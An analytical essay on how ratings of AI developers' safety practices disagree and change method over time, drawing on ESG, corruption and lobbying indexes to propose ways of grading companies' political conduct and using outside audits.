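Raters of corporate responsibility have a longer record of disagreement. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six major providers of ESG ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. A company could therefore look responsible or irresponsible to an investor depending on whose rating she bought.

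The three researchers sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three sources:

| Source | An example from AI ratings | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One rater includes lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Measurement | Both include lobbying, but one counts dollars and the other judges the company's positions | 56% |
| Weights | Both measure it in the same way, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

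The small share for weights is surprising, because arguments about indexes often focus on them. If AI ratings behave similarly, publishing the reviewers' weights would make the Index easier to check but would settle few disagreements, because how a rater measures political conduct would matter far more. The finding may not carry over to AI ratings, since those agencies rate hundreds of companies with long reporting histories and the Index covers nine.

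The AI raters agree more closely, at least about order. SaferAI and the institute both rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they rank the five in the same order except that SaferAI places Meta above Google DeepMind, by 21 percent to 20. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match the institute's at least that well, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Shared material is a likelier explanation, because the institute takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI.

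Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement about Meta to what each rating covers. They score only written commitments. Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index and AI Lab Watch also cover safety research and test results, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

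Scope cannot fully explain the disagreement, however. In the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute's reviewers also considered mainly written commitments, but they still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They may have interpreted or weighted the commitments differently, and they had newer documents, since both companies updated their frameworks in April 2026. The disagreement may also be tiny, because the companies are one percentage point apart in SaferAI's rating and a C can be barely higher than a C-.

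SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all the documents a company had published. It later rated only safety frameworks, partly because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones. As a result, a company gets no credit for a test it ran and reported unless its framework promises such tests.

The date of a rating can matter as much as its method. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 percent and OpenAI 33, but it was rating the policy Anthropic had in May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with the one that weakened its promise to pause. If SaferAI had deducted just over a point for the weaker promise, Anthropic would have lost first place, unless the new policy gained points elsewhere. The institute's grade for Anthropic's framework is for the new policy.

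Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater's general opinion of a company influences its marks in particular categories. This could affect the Index, where the same reviewer may grade Anthropic's research, its whistleblowing policy and its military work. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, which is consistent with this effect but also with Anthropic being more careful than its competitors. Comparing the reviewers' individual grades might help separate the two explanations, but only the institute has them.

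## Ways to widen the ratings and keep them comparable

Publishing the reviewers' individual grades would make the AI Safety Index easier to check, but it would add no information about lobbying sums, withdrawn promises or other conduct that the Index covers poorly. The institute needs new indicators to cover that conduct, and each one makes the next edition harder to compare with the last.

The summer 2026 edition shows how small a change can cause trouble. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators, partly so that readers could follow each company over time, and added two to the seven already in Current Harms. OpenAI's overall score then fell by 0.03, which cost it its C+. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, the two new ones changed a company's overall score by:

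2/9 × (average on the two new indicators − average on the seven old ones) ÷ 6

For OpenAI, a difference of 0.81 grade points, less than one letter grade, would account for the whole decline. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI became less careful or the institute began grading something OpenAI had done all along. Robert Trager also joined the panel between the editions, and he may grade more or less strictly than his colleagues.

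Comparing developers across countries is harder still. American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter, but nothing equivalent exists for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A rater who relies on the American filings will have precise figures for five of the nine developers and none for the Chinese ones, no matter how much influence they have in Beijing.

### Two indexes that changed their methods

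Before 2012, Transparency International converted each source's ratings into ranks before combining them in the CPI. If a source gave three countries 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, this method treated them as if they had scored 9, 4 and 3, because the order was the same. The formula introduced in 2012 keeps the distances between scores. Saisana and Saltelli (2012), who checked the new method for the European Commission in *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012 Statistical Assessment*, explain that ignoring those distances made it harder for errors in different sources to cancel out. Transparency International also replaced the old scale, which ran to 10, with one from 0 to 100 (*Governments should hear the global outcry against corruption*, 2012).

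Scores from before the change cannot be compared with later ones. An old score of 7.0 reflected a country's place among the others, so multiplying it by ten does not convert it to the new scale. Under the old method, a country could reduce bribery for years without improving its score if every other country did the same. Saisana and Saltelli give comparison over time as one reason for the change, so Transparency International gave up comparison with its past scores to make later scores comparable with one another.

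When Saisana and Saltelli removed any one of the CPI's 13 sources in the same assessment, three quarters of the countries moved by four places at most. Adding a source on legal influence might change the ranking just as little, but the sources they removed largely agreed with the rest, and the new one would probably rate the United States very differently.

In 2023, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies on information that was already public. In 2024, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information accounted for about half of their points, according to Wan and colleagues. The public learned more, but much of the increase in scores came from the researchers'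 decision to ask for reports.

In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, and the average score fell to about 40. They had good reasons to rewrite them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had reported that companies misread some indicators, that most companies satisfied many of them and that the technology was changing. An indicator that every company satisfies can't distinguish between them. But the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. Stanford University (2025) therefore reports the fall "with this change in criteria in mind".

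The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Adding these companies lowered the average, but it cannot explain why Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The new indicators might explain part of those falls. Scoring the same companies in the same year on both sets of indicators would show how much.

### How other raters score legal influence

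Raters in other fields already score lobbying and political spending, so the Future of Life Institute would not have to invent a method. The closest model is InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates about 600 companies and 300 industry groups on whether they support or obstruct climate policy. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes how its analysts collect public evidence, such as executives' statements, replies to government consultations and financial disclosures. The companies do not have to cooperate. The analysts mark relevant items from −2 for strong opposition to +2 for strong support, according to Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap*, and use the marks to produce four results:

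| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Organization Score, 0 to 100 | Whether the company's own lobbying supports or obstructs climate policy |
| Relationship Score, 0 to 100 | The same for its trade associations, with more weight for those it is closest to |
| Performance Band, A+ to F | The first two scores combined |
| Engagement Intensity, 0 to 100 | How actively the company lobbies, whichever side it takes |

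InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Leaders, 2023* (2023) reports that only 27 companies worldwide met all of its leadership criteria in September 2023. The criteria cover direction, intensity and indirect influence. An earlier InfluenceMap list of the companies with the most negative influence ranked BMW 18th and Daimler 24th.

Two features of this method would help raters of AI developers. Under the Relationship Score, a company bears part of the responsibility for what its associations do, and a larger part if it has a seat on the board. This would be a fairer way to treat Google and Meta, whose trade association opposed the Illinois audit law, than ignoring the association or treating its position as their own. InfluenceMap also gives no Organization Score to a company whose intensity is below 5. A company that says almost nothing about regulation, as xAI has mostly done,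 would go unrated instead of being rewarded for its silence.

The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) is narrower. It scores listed American companies on 24 indicators, mainly whether they publish the recipients and amounts of their election spending and whether their boards oversee it. A company gets full points for fully disclosing a type of spending or banning it, and half for partial disclosure. The average score for companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms, rose from 39.8 percent in 2015 to 60.4 percent in 2025.

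Alphabet and Meta both scored at least 90 percent on the CPA-Zicklin Index, which measures openness about election spending. The index does not cover lobbying or what the election money is for, and Meta spent more on federal lobbying in early 2026 than any other AI developer. If the Future of Life Institute copied only this method, Meta's grade would probably improve. Palantir, which brought Claude to American defence agencies, scored zero in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded and had no score.

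Most companies are much less open than Alphabet and Meta. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses companies on sustainable development, examined 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. Its *Opaque lobbying by companies with revenue of almost half of global GDP* reports that 61 percent of them commit to prohibit bribery and corruption, but only 11 percent have a public policy on lobbying and 5 percent disclose what they spend on it. Like the CPI's sources, companies seem to be clearer about bribes than about lawful influence.

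The Good Lobby, a campaign group, scores sustainability raters on how well they assess companies' political activity. It found that most of these raters largely ignore such activity, virtually all rely on what companies report about themselves, and none systematically looks for lobbying scandals. The AI Safety Index already does better, because it has an indicator for engagement with regulation and uses news reports.

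Where companies file no lobbying reports, political scientists have tried to estimate influence from surveys. They ask thousands of firms about such things as bribes and whether an owner or director has held political office. A statistical model then treats influence as a hidden quantity, much as an examiner infers a pupil's ability from her answers. In the simplest version, the probability that firm *i* answers yes to question *j* is:

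1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*d*ⱼ × influenceᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here *b* is higher for questions to which few firms answer yes, and *d* measures how much the answer reveals about influence. If *d* is zero, the question is useless. Refusals to answer can also be informative, if influential firms refuse more often. The model needs data on far more than nine companies, so it could not rank AI developers. But some of its questions would work in countries without lobbying registers. For example, a rater can often find out whether a director used to be a minister, in China as well as in France.

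### Five designs and their costs

The least disruptive choice is a companion index. The Future of Life Institute would publish a separate rating of political conduct and leave the AI Safety Index as it is, keeping the existing series intact. Readers who care only about testing could ignore the new rating, but most other people probably would too. The CPI has had companion indexes for years, and none has changed the impression that the CPI's headline score gives of rich countries.

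A profile would put the new grade beside the old ones and drop the total. Ang publishes a total, but her four separate corruption scores show what a profile can add. She found cronyism widespread in both China and Russia, but less petty theft, grand theft and speed money in China, and argues that this difference makes Chinese corruption less damaging to growth. Readers couldn't see that difference from a total alone. A profile of Anthropic could similarly show good marks for safety frameworks beside very high political spending, and let readers judge the combination. However, journalists would quickly average the grades using their own weights, and the institute would lose the headline that gets companies' attention.

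The third design keeps a fixed core and adds a module that can change. Similarly, the Center for Political Accountability tracks 318 "core" companies that have been in its index since 2015, because the membership of the S&P 500 keeps changing. The core companies' average score rose by 27 points in ten years, compared with 21 for the whole list. New members can change an average even when the existing members' scores stay the same. In the communications sector, the average fell from 83.9 to 66.6 between 2024 and 2025, while the number of companies rose from four to five. A newcomer with a score of zero would explain nearly all of that fall.

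The institute could treat its 35 older indicators as the core and use only those to measure change over time. New indicators, such as those on lobbying or abandoned promises, would go into the module. For Current Harms, each reviewer would have to give each company two letter grades, one with the new indicators and one without. The core would become less useful over time as companies learned to satisfy it and some of its tests stopped being informative, which is why Stanford's researchers rewrote theirs.

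A rating can add a new subject gradually. When InfluenceMap extended its ratings to land use in October 2022, it told investors that it was giving land-use policies a low weight at first and would increase it over time, so that scores would hardly change in the first year. But the changing weights can then move a company's score for several years, and readers may not notice.

The fourth design, scenarios, would suit conduct that leaves few documents. A rater could describe an event and ask experts how often it happens, rather than ask whether a developer is "responsible". Ang did this for countries, using scenarios based on real cases from the press and academic research. For AI developers, one might read: "A company endorses a safety bill in public while a group it funds campaigns against the bill's supporters." Legislators' staff, former employees and journalists would rate how common this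 is at each company.

The same scenarios could go to experts in Washington, Brussels and Beijing, so this is the only one of the five designs that directly addresses the lack of Chinese filings. Experts could also rate the industry as a whole, which would capture practices that all companies share. But the answers would be perceptions, with the weaknesses that the CPI's critics have described for decades. Few people know even one AI company well from the inside, and those who do may have signed agreements not to discuss it. Someone who admires Anthropic may also assume that it lobbies honestly.

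The last design is an overlap year, in which raters use the old and new methods side by side. Suppose a company gets these scores:

| Year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 | |
| 2027 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | | 1.9 |

The overlap in 2027 shows that the company improved by 0.2 under the old method and then by 0.1 under the new one. A reader who had only the 2.0 from 2026 and the 1.9 from 2028 would think it had become worse. Each company needs its own overlap, because the change of method would lower the score of a company that lobbies heavily more than the score of one that doesn't, so adding 0.4 to every new score would not make them comparable with the old ones. The reviewers would have to grade everything twice for a year, and their first grade might influence their second.

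A fixed core with an overlap year seems the best choice for the AI Safety Index. The institute already has the stable core, and its reviewers already read the evidence that both grades would depend on. The institute could also announce changes to its indicators a year in advance, as the Center for Political Accountability does.

### A seventh domain for political conduct

Suppose the institute did add political conduct to the total, as a seventh domain with the same weight as the other six:

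New score = (6 × old score + political grade) ÷ 7

A company overtakes the one above it only if its lead in the new domain is more than six times the old gap between them. This assumes that the other six grades stay the same, but the institute would have to move its indicator on regulation out of Information Sharing to avoid counting it twice.

| Company behind | Company ahead | Old gap | Lead needed in the new domain |
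|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 0.38 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | OpenAI | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| Meta | Google DeepMind | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Z.ai | Meta | 0.44 | 2.64 |
| Alibaba | Z.ai | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| xAI | Alibaba | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek | xAI | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Mistral | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.84 |

Meta could overtake Google DeepMind only if Meta got an A+ and Google DeepMind got an F, since the scale ends at 4.3. The top three are closer together, and Google DeepMind would overtake OpenAI with a C- if OpenAI got an F. That is a large difference, but the companies do differ widely in their political conduct.

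What the reviewers grade determines whether such differences appear. The grades in the next table are invented but roughly fit the companies' records. In the first version, reviewers mark down companies that spend a lot of their own money on lobbying and elections. In the second, they also count large personal gifts by leaders, such as Greg Brockman's to Leading the Future and Elon Musk's to groups supporting Donald Trump. In the third, they ignore the amounts and reward support for stronger safety rules.

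| | Old score | Company's own spending | With leaders' gifts | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | F: 2.28 | F: 2.28 | B+: 2.75 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B: 2.38 | F: 1.95 | C-: 2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C: 2.01 | C: 2.01 | D+: 1.91 |
| Meta | 1.32 | F: 1.13 | F: 1.13 | D-: 1.23 |
| xAI | 0.65 | A: 1.13 | F: 0.56 | C: 0.84 |

OpenAI comes first if only the company's own money counts. If leaders' gifts also count, Anthropic returns to first place and OpenAI falls to third. If reviewers grade direction, these five companies keep their present order and Anthropic's lead grows. Each version is defensible, so a rater who published only one would be making a political choice that readers couldn't see. InfluenceMap's separate scores for direction and intensity are better than any single grade.

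xAI's result in the first version shows another danger. It would rise from a failing grade to a D, almost level with Meta, because it spends little on lobbyists. Its models would be exactly as dangerous as before.

A smaller weight would limit such effects. If political conduct had a share *w* of the total, OpenAI could pass Anthropic only if *w* times its lead in the new domain exceeded (1 − *w*) × 0.38. Even with the largest possible lead, 4.3 points, *w* would have to be more than about 8 percent. The World Benchmarking Alliance gives lobbying less than that in one of its climate assessments, where the three indicators in *Policy engagement* carry 1, 2 and 2 percent of a company's performance score, or 5 percent in total. At that weight, the institute could say that it had included lobbying, but even the worst political record could not put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

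The Chinese developers need different treatment. If reviewers gave them an F because no filings exist, they would punish the companies for their country's laws. If the institute left the domain blank and averaged the other six, the domain could raise or lower their American competitors' totals but not theirs. InfluenceMap has had the same problem. Its *Corporate Climate Policy Footprint* (2021) says that poor transparency and data limited its method in China, India and Brazil, and three years later InfluenceMap still listed China as an area for growth. It marks companies "n/a" when it has too little evidence. For AI developers, the most honest arrangement would be to keep the political grade outside the total and write "not rated" wherever the evidence is missing.

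### Evidence that companies do not control

New indicators will not help much if companies supply all the evidence for them. Lobbying reports are better because American law requires them, so a company cannot leave out a bad quarter. They contain little about payments to trade associations and political nonprofits, but many large companies now disclose these voluntarily. Visa, for instance, promises to list every American trade association it pays $25,000 or more a year, along with the total that goes to lobbying. In the 2025 CPA-Zicklin Index, half of the S&P 500 companies disclosed at least some information about their payments to political nonprofits, or restricted them, up from about 25% in 2015.

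The Future of Life Institute could add such a request to its survey and publish the names of companies that refuse. OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to call the request impractical, because a large part of American business already complies with it. The answers would still depend on the companies' honesty, but an official filing by the recipient might later expose a false one, so lying would be riskier than not answering.

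Outside tests of models are a second kind of evidence, although developers control access before release. In 2026 the institute began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator. The answers help reviewers decide how much to trust a good result, but they don't cover tests the company never allowed.

An audit could go further. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would read internal records, interview staff and examine how the company trains its models and divides its computing power. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

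| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more private access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
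| 4 | That the company has not deceived them in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Audits would be especially useful against selective disclosure, because an auditor with access to internal records could examine practices the company chose not to publish. If Z.ai or Mistral has a good but unpublished whistleblowing policy, an auditor could also confirm this without releasing the document.

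Audits would do much less about legal influence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but they don't list lobbying. An auditor could in principle check a company's account of its political payments, but someone would have to add that to the job. Better audits would therefore make the existing safety grades more accurate but would not fill the main gap in political evidence.

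Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before those standards exist. How much raters gain will depend on what the auditors may see and publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry.

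The promise covers the owners of five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index and none of the Chinese or European ones, so raters may soon have much better evidence about American companies than about the others. A thorough audit will tend to find more faults than a superficial one, so a company could look worse because it allowed more access. Raters should print the level of assurance beside the result and not treat a clean report at level 1 as better than a critical one at level 2.

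### Objections to wider ratings

Many people will object that grading political conduct makes a safety rating partisan. InfluenceMap tries to avoid this by judging companies against outside authorities, mainly the United Nations' climate science panel, rather than its own staff's views on policy. Raters of AI developers would struggle to do the same, because experts agree much less about which AI laws would reduce risk than about how to limit warming. A rating that rewarded support for SB 315 would in effect reward agreement with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such laws.

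The institute could avoid most of this problem by grading disclosure and consistency. In his foreword to the CPA-Zicklin report, the Harvard law professor John Coates writes that nearly 90 percent of Americans, including large majorities in both parties, want corporations to disclose to investors how they use money for political influence. To grade consistency, a reviewer can compare a company's lobbying with its own promises, without deciding whether a bill is wise. The institute already advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments.

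A company can do well on disclosure while running a large campaign against safety testing, provided it reports the campaign, and it cannot fail on consistency if it has never promised anything. A rater who cares about risk will therefore still want to grade the direction of a company's campaigning. If the rater publishes that grade separately and states the standard it used, readers who distrust the grade can ignore it.

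A second objection is that wider ratings are easier to game. Companies can raise a disclosure score quickly. In the CPA-Zicklin Index, the retailer Dollar Tree went from 2.9 percent to 82.9 percent in one year, and the chipmaker Micron from 27.1 to 98.6. These companies may have become much more open, which is what the index is for, but the scores do not show whether they changed their political spending. AI developers could likewise publish a detailed lobbying policy and carry on lobbying as before.

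A company can't easily improve its spending figures in official filings by writing a good policy, but it can move the money to places the rater does not count, such as a trade association or an executive's personal account. The best protection is to combine several kinds of evidence that are hard to manipulate all at once. If a company's reported lobbying falls while its trade associations spend more, a rater who tracks both will notice. Raters could also keep some scenarios secret until the experts have answered, but this would be less fair to companies because they would have less warning of what counts.

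The strongest of the three objections is that a wider rating would make the safety message less clear. Adding a seventh domain would cut the weight of every existing subject, including dangerous-capability tests and safeguards, by a seventh. xAI's hypothetical rise to a D shows how this could change a developer's grade. A grade that rises when a developer dismisses its lobbyists doesn't help a hospital choose a carefully tested model.

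This is a good reason to keep political conduct out of the total, but the institute should still grade it. It could print the six-domain score as it does now and put two political grades beside it, one for disclosure and one for direction, with the amount spent in dollars. The hospital would read the six-domain score, while a legislator about to hear testimony from the same company would have good reason to read the political grades and spending.
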